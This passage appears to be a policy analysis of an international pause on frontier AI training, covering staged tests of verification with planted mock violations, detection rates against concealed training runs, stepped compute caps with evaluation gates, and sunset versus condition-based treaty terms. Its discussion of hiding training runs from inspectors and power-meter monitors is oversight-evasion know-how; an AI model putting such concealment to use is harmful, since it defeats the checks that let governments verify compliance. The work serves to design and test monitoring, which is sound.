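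### Testing the system with planted violations

The parties could test the whole system by staging violations, much as airport security agencies send staff through checkpoints with mock weapons. During a trial of perhaps a year, inspectors would use the monitoring designed for the higher cap while the old cap stayed in force. A separate team would secretly start mock violations at real data centres, and the parties would count how many the inspectors found. A mock training run could use meaningless data, so that it left realistic traces but produced no useful model.

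Each side should design the test violations planted on the other's territory, since a state eager to resume training might make its own too easy to find. The planting team would also have to file a sealed notice of each one in advance, so that a state caught in a real violation could not claim it was part of the test.

The minimum detection rate determines how many mock violations the trial needs. These numbers would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least the required minimum:

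| Required detection rate | Mock violations needed if inspectors catch them all | Needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A requirement of 80% or 90% looks feasible within a year, but 99% probably isn't. The parties would also have to limit false alarms, or inspectors could pass by reporting every site. If they checked 1,000 sites every day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they would wrongly suspect about one site a day.

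Repeated inspections can make up for a weak method. If each inspection has a 50% chance of catching a hidden training run, four independent inspections have about a 94% chance of catching it (1 − 0.5⁴). This works only if the run lasts long enough to be inspected several times. A nine-week run might face only two monthly inspections, which would lower the chance of catching it to 75%.

The rounds also have to be independent, and often they will not be, because a run hidden well enough to escape one inspection is likely to escape the next. In Kimpson and colleagues' test, the meter caught 44% of runs within an hour against the best concealment strategy. If each hour had been an independent chance of detection, it would have caught 97% within six hours, but it caught 75%. About 13% escaped for the whole day, and nearly all of those would have escaped however long the test ran. The trial should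 therefore leave some mock violations in place for several rounds and measure the combined detection rate. Using different methods, such as a power meter and interviews with staff, would help more than repeating the same one.

Researchers have already run small versions of this test. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings from a chip that ran training episodes hidden within declared work for users. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites a public collection that includes 680 recordings of disguised workloads. Both used a single type of chip in a laboratory, so they were far more limited than a trial across many data centres in rival countries would be.

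Detection of undeclared sites would be the hardest part to test. A state would have to hide thousands of its own chips at such a site and see whether the other side found them. The other side's intelligence services might find the site and say nothing, to avoid revealing how they found it, so the measured detection rate could be lower than the true rate.

### Whether the tools must exist before a pause

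Some people think a pause should not begin until its participants can verify it, because an unverified pause would mainly reward whoever cheats. In its June statement, Anthropic made it a condition of a pause among laboratories in several countries "that each can verify that the others have actually stopped", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The company argued that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. It promised research to help build verification systems, according to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*.

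Others would start with the crude tools that already exist and use the pause to build better ones. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant monitoring that needed fewer visits. They argue that waiting makes verification harder, because chips spread and better algorithms reduce the number needed for a dangerous run. If the computing required keeps falling threefold each year, a run that now needs 10,000 chips would need only about 370 after three years of delay, too few for satellites to find.

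If the verification tools are ready before a pause begins, verification is less likely to delay its end. The parties could begin raising the cap as soon as they were satisfied about safety. But they would still need a trial, since a system that can confirm that development has stopped may be unable to enforce a limit that allows some of it. The greater risk is that the tools are never good enough to satisfy everyone, so no pause begins.

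If the pause begins before adequate verification tools exist, building them becomes one of the conditions for ending it. The agreement would need to assign money, staff and deadlines to this work from the first day. Otherwise the pause could continue after the safety problems had been solved, because nobody could check compliance with a higher cap. The crude verification used in the meantime would also be intrusive and expensive, so governments would be under pressure to relax the limits before better tools were ready.

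Starting with existing tools seems easier to justify for a full stop, because inspectors can disconnect any chips they cannot monitor. That argument does not apply to raising the cap. If the monitoring fails its trial, the parties could keep the old cap or allow larger runs only at sites where inspectors can watch everything.

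## Raising the compute limit in steps, with tests between them

Neither Finke nor the MIRI draft sets out a procedure for raising the cap in steps. A simple one looks like this:

1. Set a starting cap, C₀.
2. Allow training runs up to the current cap.
3. Test the resulting models.
4. Watch those models in use for a fixed observation period, T.
5. If they pass an evaluation gate (a set of tests that the parties chose beforehand), multiply the cap by a step factor, k, and return to step 2.
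6. If they fail, hold the cap or lower it until developers have fixed the problem, then test again.

If the cap starts at C₀ and is multiplied by k after each successful round of tests, it is C₀ × kⁿ after n successful rounds. The cap is on compute because inspectors can estimate how much a run will use before it starts. Whether the cap rises again depends on the test results.

### Resuming on a safety threshold

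The idea of resuming only at a safety threshold comes from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work. The first developer then contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once a safety threshold is reached.

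The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to end the pause.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that training may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor |
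| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator, on an auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to voluntary pausing and find the mutual auditor particularly promising. They worry that an agreement among competitors might break competition law, and they doubt that companies would sign one. The company pauses of 2026 were closest to voluntary pausing, but competitors kept training.

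Under coordinated pausing, developers keep going until a model fails a test, so they would continue if a test were missing or inconclusive. A staged cap would stay where it was in that case, which makes it more cautious than coordinated pausing but also more likely to delay harmless work.

Alaga and Schuett also suggest setting the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests to end a pause than the ones it failed. A staged cap could also have two thresholds. The parties would raise the cap if models cleared the higher threshold, lower it if they fell below the lower one, and otherwise leave it unchanged. With a single threshold, chance variation in a borderline model's results could push the cap up one year and down the next.

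### A schedule starting from 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose the cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft sets its ban, and the parties triple it each year after a successful test. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the effective compute allowed under the cap would rise ninefold a year. Even if the cap never rose, algorithmic improvements alone would multiply the effective compute it allows by 27 after three years.

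The threefold figure is probably too low, because it comes from a 2024 study that covered only pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the available estimates and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess also includes post-training and better data.

| Years since the start | Frozen cap: effective compute at 3× a year | Frozen cap: at 10× a year | Cap if tripled yearly (FLOP) | Tripled cap: effective compute at 3× a year | Tripled cap: at 10× a year |
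|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3×10²⁴ | 9 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 9×10²⁴ | 81 | 900 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,000 | 2.7×10²⁵ | 729 | 27,000 |

The table gives effective compute as a multiple of its starting level. At the tenfold rate, the three negotiated increases would multiply effective compute by 27, while better algorithms and data, which need no approval, would multiply it by a further 1,000.

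The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure in its title. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds yearly savings of between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. A cap frozen for three years would allow 8 times the starting effective compute at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 125,000 times at the high end. Writing a ten-year schedule of increases into a treaty based on these estimates would be reckless.

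All these rates also come from years when training runs were growing quickly, and a pause might slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Developers gained more from these innovations each year partly because their computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year. That part of the progress would stop under a frozen cap. According to Epoch AI, the paper's results imply a rate of only 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, though they extrapolate from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller.

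Better data could keep progress fast for a while. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, and Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities with 3% of the compute. Companies might use their larger models from before the pause to train models under the cap. But distillation mainly helps a small model approach the larger one's abilities and does little to help it exceed them.

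Progress would therefore probably be fast until the capped models had caught up with the best models from before the pause, and slower afterwards. If the best earlier model had used 10²⁶ FLOP, tripling the limit every year would close the gap in about two years at the threefold rate and in 16 months at the tenfold rate. Until then, new models would mostly do what existing ones already could, and testers could compare the two, so the early steps would be a fairly safe way to rehearse the procedure.

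### Correcting the cap for better algorithms

The parties could decide how fast effective compute should grow and work backwards to the cap. If they want it to grow by a factor g in each round, and algorithms improve by a factor d each year, the step factor is k = g ÷ dᵀ, with T in years. For one-year rounds this gives:

| Intended yearly rise in effective compute | Change in the cap if d = 3 | Change in the cap if d = 10 |
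|---|---|---|
| None | Divide by 3 | Divide by 10 |
| 3-fold | Leave unchanged | Multiply by 0.3 |
| 9-fold | Multiply by 3 | Multiply by 0.9 |

Tripling the compute cap every year would raise effective compute ninefold a year if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead, the cap would have to fall by a tenth each year to keep the rise to ninefold.

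The correction matters most after a failed test. If the parties held the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP for another year, at the tenfold rate developers could train the equivalent of a run ten times larger. To keep effective compute constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP. The model that failed would still exist under a lower cap, and *The Closing Window* points out that a state probably could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

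Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest measuring d with a panel of experts that meets regularly and can revise the limit quickly. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. The panel would give models a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a new model matched an earlier one's results with less compute. If the new model needed only a quarter as much, for example, the panel could cut the limit to a quarter of its previous level. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

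Under the MIRI draft, some of the data would come from evaluating models from monitored runs, but results from small runs can be misleading. Epoch AI reports that in one comparison the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. A panel that measured only the smaller run would have underestimated the gain by a factor of about four. The panel should measure progress at several sizes and extrapolate to the next cap.

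The cap can't keep falling for long. To offset tenfold yearly progress, it would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years, or within about four years at the threefold rate. Unmonitored clusters can easily reach 10²² FLOP, and enforcing a still lower cap would mean policing clusters far too small to find. A staged plan that lasts longer than this probably also needs limits on research, such as MIRI's list of approved training techniques.

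### Step size, waiting time and who goes first

Raising the cap by a small factor each time keeps each new model close to those already tested, but it is slow. Getting from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes ten rounds if the cap doubles each time, seven if it triples and three if it rises tenfold. Steps can also be too small to be useful. If inspectors can estimate the size of a run only to within a factor of two, they cannot enforce a rise of 50%, and a slightly larger model may not differ enough from the last one for people to learn much from testing it.

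The steps can vary in size. While models trained under the limit are weaker than those already in wide use, the parties could raise the limit on effective compute tenfold at a time without producing unfamiliar capabilities. Above that level, they could double or triple it at each step.

The observation period has to be long enough to run proper tests and to find faults that appear only in ordinary use. One company's experience suggests that three months is too short. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But algorithms keep improving during the wait. At the tenfold annual rate, they improve by a factor of about 3 in six months and 100 in two years. A longer wait would produce better evidence about the current model, but the next model would differ more from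 it. Six months to a year seems a reasonable compromise, and any longer period would need a correction to the cap partway through.

The parties must also decide who may train at the new limit first. If every developer may, the risk grows with each run. With a 2% chance of a serious undetected fault per run, ten independent runs would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one. Restricting the larger runs to a few licensed developers reduces that risk and the number of sites to inspect, but it gives those companies a lead, and states without a licensed developer would object.

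A joint project could instead train one model at the next level while everyone else waited. The MIRI draft would already allow this, since its technical body may authorise runs above the ban for safety evaluations. If the project trained with three times the compute allowed to others, and their cap stayed the same in FLOP, they could match its model after a year if training efficiency improved threefold a year, and in under six months if it improved tenfold a year. The project would have to finish its tests within that time, or the parties would have to lower the cap for everyone else.

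### Jumps between steps and gains after training

The formula for k treats progress as smooth, but progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. More recently, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times faster than before. If an innovation as large as the transformer arrived between two gates, in addition to a tripled cap and a year's threefold gain in efficiency, the next model would have about 65 times the effective compute of the last one tested.

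Raising the compute limit can cause a sudden jump in capabilities, because some techniques help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason would have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. During a pause, researchers would accumulate ideas that they could not try at scale, and several might start to work after the same increase in the limit.

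Testing a model during training could reveal a jump in its abilities before the run was complete. The MIRI draft lets inspectors request copies of a model during the run, and lets the technical body pause the run if the copies show worrying abilities. In a staged scheme, inspectors could test the model when its training compute passed the old cap, and again at one and a half times and twice that cap. The parties could also avoid approving new training techniques in the same round as a higher cap. Otherwise, if the model behaved badly, nobody would know which change was responsible.

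Models can also improve after they pass the tests. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique often improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, so one good technique could do more than tripling the cap twice. A limit on the size of post-training runs would not stop a technique that needed little compute. Users can get better results without any further training by letting a model run for longer.

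The gate therefore has to measure what a model could do with the best available methods and a generous running time. It is easy to leave some of those methods out. Anthropic admitted that some of its 2024 tests omitted basic ones, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Testers also cannot use techniques that have not been invented yet, so the parties should leave a margin for later gains and require a substantially modified model to pass the gate again.

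### Chips that accumulate during the pause

A pause on training need not stop chip production. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI data listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Some suppliers' output is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

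If capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold over a three-year pause. If the pause ended abruptly, the first run could use 35 times the compute of the largest earlier run. Better algorithms would multiply this by 27 if they improved threefold a year, raising effective compute about 950-fold, or by 1,000 if they improved tenfold a year, raising it about 35,000-fold. Developers would go from the best model of 2026 to a far more powerful one without having seen any in between.

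These figures are probably too high, because companies buy chips partly to train larger models, and a pause would remove that reason. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Investors might not support that growth if neither company could train a successor to its current models. But chips also run existing models for customers, so demand would not disappear. Few of the new chips would sit idle, and their owners could switch them to training within days.

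Raising the cap in steps prevents this leap as long as everyone obeys, since a developer with 35 times as many chips still has to stop at the cap. But the extra chips make cheating faster. Finke notes that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site takes twelve. Other states would have months to notice if a violator had to build a site first, but might have only days if the chips were already installed.

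The parties could limit chip production to preserve that warning time, but this would also restrict ordinary AI services. A milder rule would let chip numbers grow only at monitored sites. It would not give the same warning, because a government could still expel the inspectors and start training. *The Closing Window* adds that states expecting a limit might stockpile chips before it takes effect. They would have a similar reason to stockpile before each planned increase.

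### Gates that pass by habit

After several successful rounds of testing, reviewers may come to expect success, and companies will have planned around the next increase in the limit. The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing severe risks, shows how a condition for proceeding can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, came close to a staged scheme. It called for a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that tests should show a model would stay below a danger level even if its effective compute grew sixfold. Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to show that models had this buffer,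 because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and changed the policy to reflect this.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and requires a general risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The company's judgement has replaced a fixed multiple of compute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also ties its safeguards to critical capabilities.

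The change is reasonable because capability matters more than FLOP and the sixfold buffer required a prediction that nobody could make. But the new trigger is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic wrote in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. A treaty could keep both kinds of trigger, requiring new tests after a fixed rise in estimated effective compute or whenever inspectors saw an unexpected gain in capability.

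Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute to define a dangerous acceleration. Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly growth factor, so a ninefold annual rise in effective compute would become 81-fold, and a tenfold annual gain from algorithms would become hundredfold. Existing models could cause such an acceleration by doing AI research, even if nobody trained a model above the cap. Any sign of it should therefore suspend the schedule, whatever the latest models scored on the tests.

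A few rules would make reviewers less likely to pass models out of habit. The parties could fix the pass mark before training begins and treat a late or incomplete test as a reason to leave the cap where it is. They could also include models with planted faults in each round without telling the reviewers which ones they were. Without this check, a long series of passes could mean either that the models were safe or that the reviewers approved everything.

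### Small steps or one late release

Suppose two plans both reach 729 times the starting effective compute after three years. The first raises it in three ninefold steps, with tests to pass after each. The second holds it constant for three years and then allows the whole increase at once. If models become dangerous at some unknown level in between, the first dangerous model under the stepped plan will have at most nine times that level of effective compute. Under the single release, it could have hundreds of times that level.

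The stepped plan also reaches the danger sooner. If the danger begins at 50 times the starting level, the stepped plan crosses that point in the second round, and researchers have a year less to prepare than under the single release. Whether that year is worth more than the chance to study intermediate models depends on what is holding research back. Amodei's view is that the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them, which would favour steps. If MIRI is right that the first serious failure could be irreversible, the extra year looks more valuable, because being only nine times past the danger point may not help. A full stop is also easier to verify than a series of partial limits.

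However, the parties can start late and still raise the limit in small steps. Lifting it all at once has little advantage besides speed, because the accumulated chips, improved algorithms and untested ideas would all go into one model. A sensible schedule might allow fairly large steps until new models matched the best ones from before the pause, since people already live with those abilities. It would then hold the limit there until researchers had evidence that their methods worked on stronger models, and continue in small steps.

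## A fixed end date compared with an end that depends on conditions

A staged schedule works only while the parties can agree, at each gate, on whether the latest models passed. At some point they may fail to agree on anything, so negotiators have to specify in the original agreement what happens to the compute cap by default in that case.

A sunset clause ends the limits on a set date unless the parties renew them, while a condition-based pause keeps the limits until the parties agree that developers have met some condition. A two-stage agreement keeps the limits in force for a first term while a new organisation works out what the conditions should be.

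| Design | If the parties cannot agree | Premature lifting | Overlong holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The limits lapse on the set date | Likely if safety research takes longer than the term | Limited, because the pause can outlast the danger by one term at most unless the parties renew it |
| Condition-based pause | The limits stay | Less likely, unless the condition tracks the danger badly or a major party leaves | Likely, because a party with a veto can prolong the pause |
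| Two-stage agreement | The limits stay for the first term, then lapse or continue, depending on the text | Unlikely in the first term; afterwards it depends on the default | Possible in the first term if research goes quickly; afterwards it depends on the default |

The MIRI draft proposes a pause with no fixed end date, which would last until certain conditions are met. *What's in a Pause?*, a 2023 essay, proposed something similar. Bans on dangerous types of model would be indefinite, but a governing body would relax the rules in one area at a time as safety experts came to agree. The essay argued that technology would quickly outpace any fixed policy.

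When governments can't agree, the default outcome strengthens the side that prefers it. A government that wants to resume training can reject every proposal and wait for a fixed end date, but if the pause ends only when conditions are met, a government that would lose from a restart can block it just as easily.

When the parties are deadlocked, the better default depends on how likely and how harmful each error is. Suppose the chance that the danger remains is p. If the limits lapse while the danger remains, the harm is H. If the limits stay after the danger has passed, the loss is D, the benefits that people forgo until the next decision. Letting the limits lapse does less harm on average when pH is smaller than (1 − p)D. H must therefore be less than nine times D if p is 10%, and less than D if p is 50%.

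MIRI's researchers count human extinction in H, so they would keep the limits at almost any p. Someone who thinks people could repair the damage from a bad model, and who expects better models to bring new medicines soon, might let the limits end by default. Frequent reviews strengthen the case for keeping the limits, because D then covers only the time until the next review. Scher and colleagues think even the three years between review conferences in their draft may be too long.

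A sunset clause is especially risky if the pause has to last for decades, because every renewal must succeed. Suppose the pause needs to last 30 years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. With five-year terms, the parties must renew five times, and the pause has about a 59% chance of lasting. With two-year terms, they must renew 14 times, and the chance falls to about 23%.

### Duration clauses in past treaties

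Earlier negotiators chose several different defaults, as the treaties in Finke's survey illustrate.

| Treaty | Duration | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until the end of 1936, then until two years after any party gives notice | The limits stay |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then an extension whose length a majority chooses | Not stated |
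| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions by agreement | The limits lapse |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five by agreement | The limits lapse |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | The limits stay |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985), Montreal Protocol (1987), Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | The obligations stay |

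None of these treaties has a condition for ending once its limits have achieved their purpose, probably because most of them restrict things that the negotiators expected to remain dangerous. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, had no reason to specify when anthrax weapons would become acceptable again. A pause on frontier AI, by contrast, usually rests on the hope that researchers can make the forbidden activity safe. The lack of precedent is therefore only weak evidence that an exit condition would fail.

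To prevent an accidental lapse, START required the two governments to meet at least a year before its 15-year term ended to consider an extension. They let it expire in December 2009 anyway, while still negotiating its replacement. New START took effect in February 2011, so for 14 months neither country could inspect the other's missiles under either treaty.

The *New START Treaty* allowed an extension of no more than five years. The United States and Russia agreed to the extension on February 3, 2021, two days before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. (Finke puts the agreement a month before expiry.) In September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without either government having to declare that the limits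 were no longer useful. A sunset clause could end an AI pause in the same way if one government left an offer to extend it unanswered during an unrelated dispute.

The Washington Naval Treaty had the opposite default. It would continue past 1936 unless a party gave notice to end it, and any one party could end it for all. Time reported that Japan gave notice in the last days of 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date.

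Negotiators can also give the parts of an agreement different lifetimes. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the limits on warships ran until the end of 1936, but the rules on submarine warfare had no time limit. An AI agreement could set an expiry date for the compute cap but not for the inspections or the chip register. Governments would then still know who was training which models if the cap lapsed by accident.

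### Preparing for the day after

The naval treaties included something close to a pause. With a few exceptions, the parties could not start building new battleships for ten years, and the London treaty extended the ban to the end of 1936. Britain began building two battleships, King George V and Prince of Wales, on January 1, 1937, the first day after the ban. Japan had started designing the Yamato, the heaviest battleship ever built, in 1934, and began building it in November 1937. The treaties allowed design work, so both navies did it while the ban was in force.

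AI developers could prepare more thoroughly for the end of a pause if its date were fixed. They could buy chips, build data centres, collect data and write the code for their next large training run. Investors might hesitate to fund this during an open-ended pause, but with a fixed end date they would know when their money could start to earn a return. The stock of chips would therefore probably grow faster with a fixed end date.

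Finke points out that the parties might have to extend the limits to cover such preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. They could limit how many chips each company holds, for example, but inspectors could hardly stop engineers from planning.

A known end date also gives states less reason to comply. On Finke's assumptions, states would comply mainly to protect their reputation, which matters most when they expect years of further cooperation. Suppose the agreement is worth v a year to a state, and breaking it early would bring a one-time gain of G but forfeit the benefits of the remaining years. With t years left, the state gains by breaking it once vt falls below G. If G equals two years of benefits, that happens in the last two years. Rivals can do the same calculation and may break the agreement earlier so that others don't do it first. A good chance of renewal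 reduces the problem, because each state then still has future benefits to lose.

A condition-based pause also gives the companies with the most money a stronger reason to fund safety research than a sunset clause does, because they can't resume until somebody has met the condition. Under a sunset clause, they may resume on the set date whether or not anyone has learned to control stronger models. However, a condition-based pause also gives these companies a reason to argue for an easier condition.

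### Signing for a term and bargaining over its renewal

The main attraction of an end date is that it makes governments more willing to sign. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found, in a random sample of international agreements, that states used limited durations more often when they were less certain how the future would affect their benefits. The formal model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* gives a reason. If states do not know how an agreement will divide the gains, they can sign for a limited time, learn from experience and renegotiate. Renegotiation is less attractive when results vary a lot by chance, because the parties then learn less from them.

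It is very uncertain who would gain from a pause on frontier AI. Under an open-ended agreement, the United States would give up its lead for an unknown time, and China could gain a veto over the restart. China would worry that American companies could keep using the better models they had trained before the pause. A fixed term limits how long either government could be bound by an agreement that turns out badly for it.

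The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, got its 25-year term for similar reasons. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 had no end date. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the treaty, America's European allies demanded a limit because they feared for their security and their economies. Italy and Germany were among those who insisted, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australia's prime minister objected that even 25 years was too long because nobody could know how the situation would develop in that time.

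Under the unusual clause that resulted, a conference would decide by majority after 25 years whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or run for one or more further fixed periods (United Nations, 1995). Letting the treaty lapse was not an option, and the clause did not cover what would happen if no option won a majority.

*Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes several proposals that governments made for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the 1995 conference. Nigeria suggested a single extension of 10 to 15 years. South Africa proposed an endless series of fixed periods, with a vote in favour required before each new one could begin. Mexico suggested a "red light" approach, in which another conference would meet after 25 years and could decide to end the treaty. If states could not agree, the treaty would have ended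 under the South African plan but continued under the Mexican one.

The United States and Russia wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. They needed at least 86 votes, and in September 1994 the US government counted only 50 to 60 supporters. The American ambassador Thomas Graham travelled to more than 50 countries to find the rest. Many non-nuclear states did not want to give up the leverage that a renewal vote gave them over the nuclear powers. Egypt also used Graham's visits to object that Israel had stayed outside the treaty.

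The conference made the treaty permanent without a formal vote, because everyone accepted that a majority existed. In return, non-nuclear states obtained stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). One goal was to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996. Negotiators finished it on time, but it has never entered into force. Because the NPT was already permanent, the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

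An AI pause that came up for renewal every few years would attract the same kind of bargaining. China could ask for relief from American chip export controls each time, and smaller states could ask for access to the best existing models. Some of those demands might be reasonable, but whether the pause continued would depend partly on disputes unrelated to whether larger models were safe.

The NPT's history partly supports both designs. The 25-year term helped bring in states that would not have accepted a permanent treaty, and the treaty then became permanent. But governments negotiating over AI know this history, and some may suspect that a temporary pause would also become permanent. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling, which was due for review by 1990 and is still in force, would add to their suspicion.

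A treaty of unlimited duration may not last either. Scher and colleagues give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which had no end date. The United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations. An open-ended pause wouldn't lapse through inaction, but a government that no longer wanted to take part could still leave.

### Limits first, conditions later

A two-stage agreement is meant to let governments put off choosing between a date and a condition until they know enough to write a good condition. Finke bases the idea on the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to research on the ozone layer but set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage it. They added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol, once they were ready to specify them.

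Finke would change the order for AI, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The restrictions would apply from the first day, and the parties would later set the conditions for relaxing them. Finke also expects the first stage to produce useful evidence, since the parties could observe how the restrictions affected safety research before deciding what to require of that research.

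Changing the order also changes who benefits from delay. Companies could keep selling the chemicals during the ozone talks, so governments that wanted limits had to push for a result. With an AI pause, the limits would already be in place during the first stage. Developers and the governments that support them would want the conditions for resuming settled quickly, while anyone content with the pause could take their time. The ozone treaties show that governments can agree on a process before its substance, but they provide little evidence about how the second stage would go for AI.

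A closer precedent is the White House's October 2014 pause on new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, those likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The White House also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on these experiments.

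A federal advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. On December 19, 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing proposed experiments, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause after three years and two months.

The government met the stated condition for ending this pause, which required only that a review procedure exist. The experiments themselves were no safer in December 2017 than they had been in 2014. Lifting the pause was defensible because reviewers could now reject a dangerous proposal, but whether it was safe depended on how well they did their job.

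An AI agreement could accidentally repeat this. Finke describes the first stage as ending when the new organisation has produced its specification. The agreement's text would need to make clear that the cap stays in place until developers have met that specification. Otherwise, the cap could end as soon as the specification was written. The American case was also much simpler, because one government controlled the money and could write the rules without a foreign rival's consent.

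### Finke's timetable and the speed of AI

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the pause. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to accept them. Finke expects some governments to worry about AI more than others, and thinks that requiring the parties' acceptance would prevent the organisation from imposing conditions that were too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A separate clause would let a state leave early after extraordinary events.

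The extension also requires agreement, so a deadlock would presumably end the limits after five years. The plan therefore shares the main weakness of a sunset clause, because a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would stop a small state from doing this but probably not the United States or China. The recommendation does not specify what would happen if the parties were still deadlocked after seven years.

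Five years is a long time at the pace of 2026, when Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November. A pause would prevent most of that progress, but models would still gain from better algorithms and data. Suppose the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP and the best pre-pause model used 10²⁶. The table compares the effective compute available under the cap with that of the pre-pause model.

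| Years since the start | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | If it improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 times the earlier model | Equal to it |
| 5 | 2.4 times | 1,000 times |
| 7 | 22 times | 100,000 times |

New models would overtake the old frontier after about four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one, in both cases before the conditions were due. The larger figures are probably too high, because a frozen cap would also slow algorithmic progress. But even at the slower rate, the parties would have no agreed conditions when models under the cap started to become unfamiliar. Finke's five years would be much safer if the parties also lowered the cap regularly to offset better algorithms.

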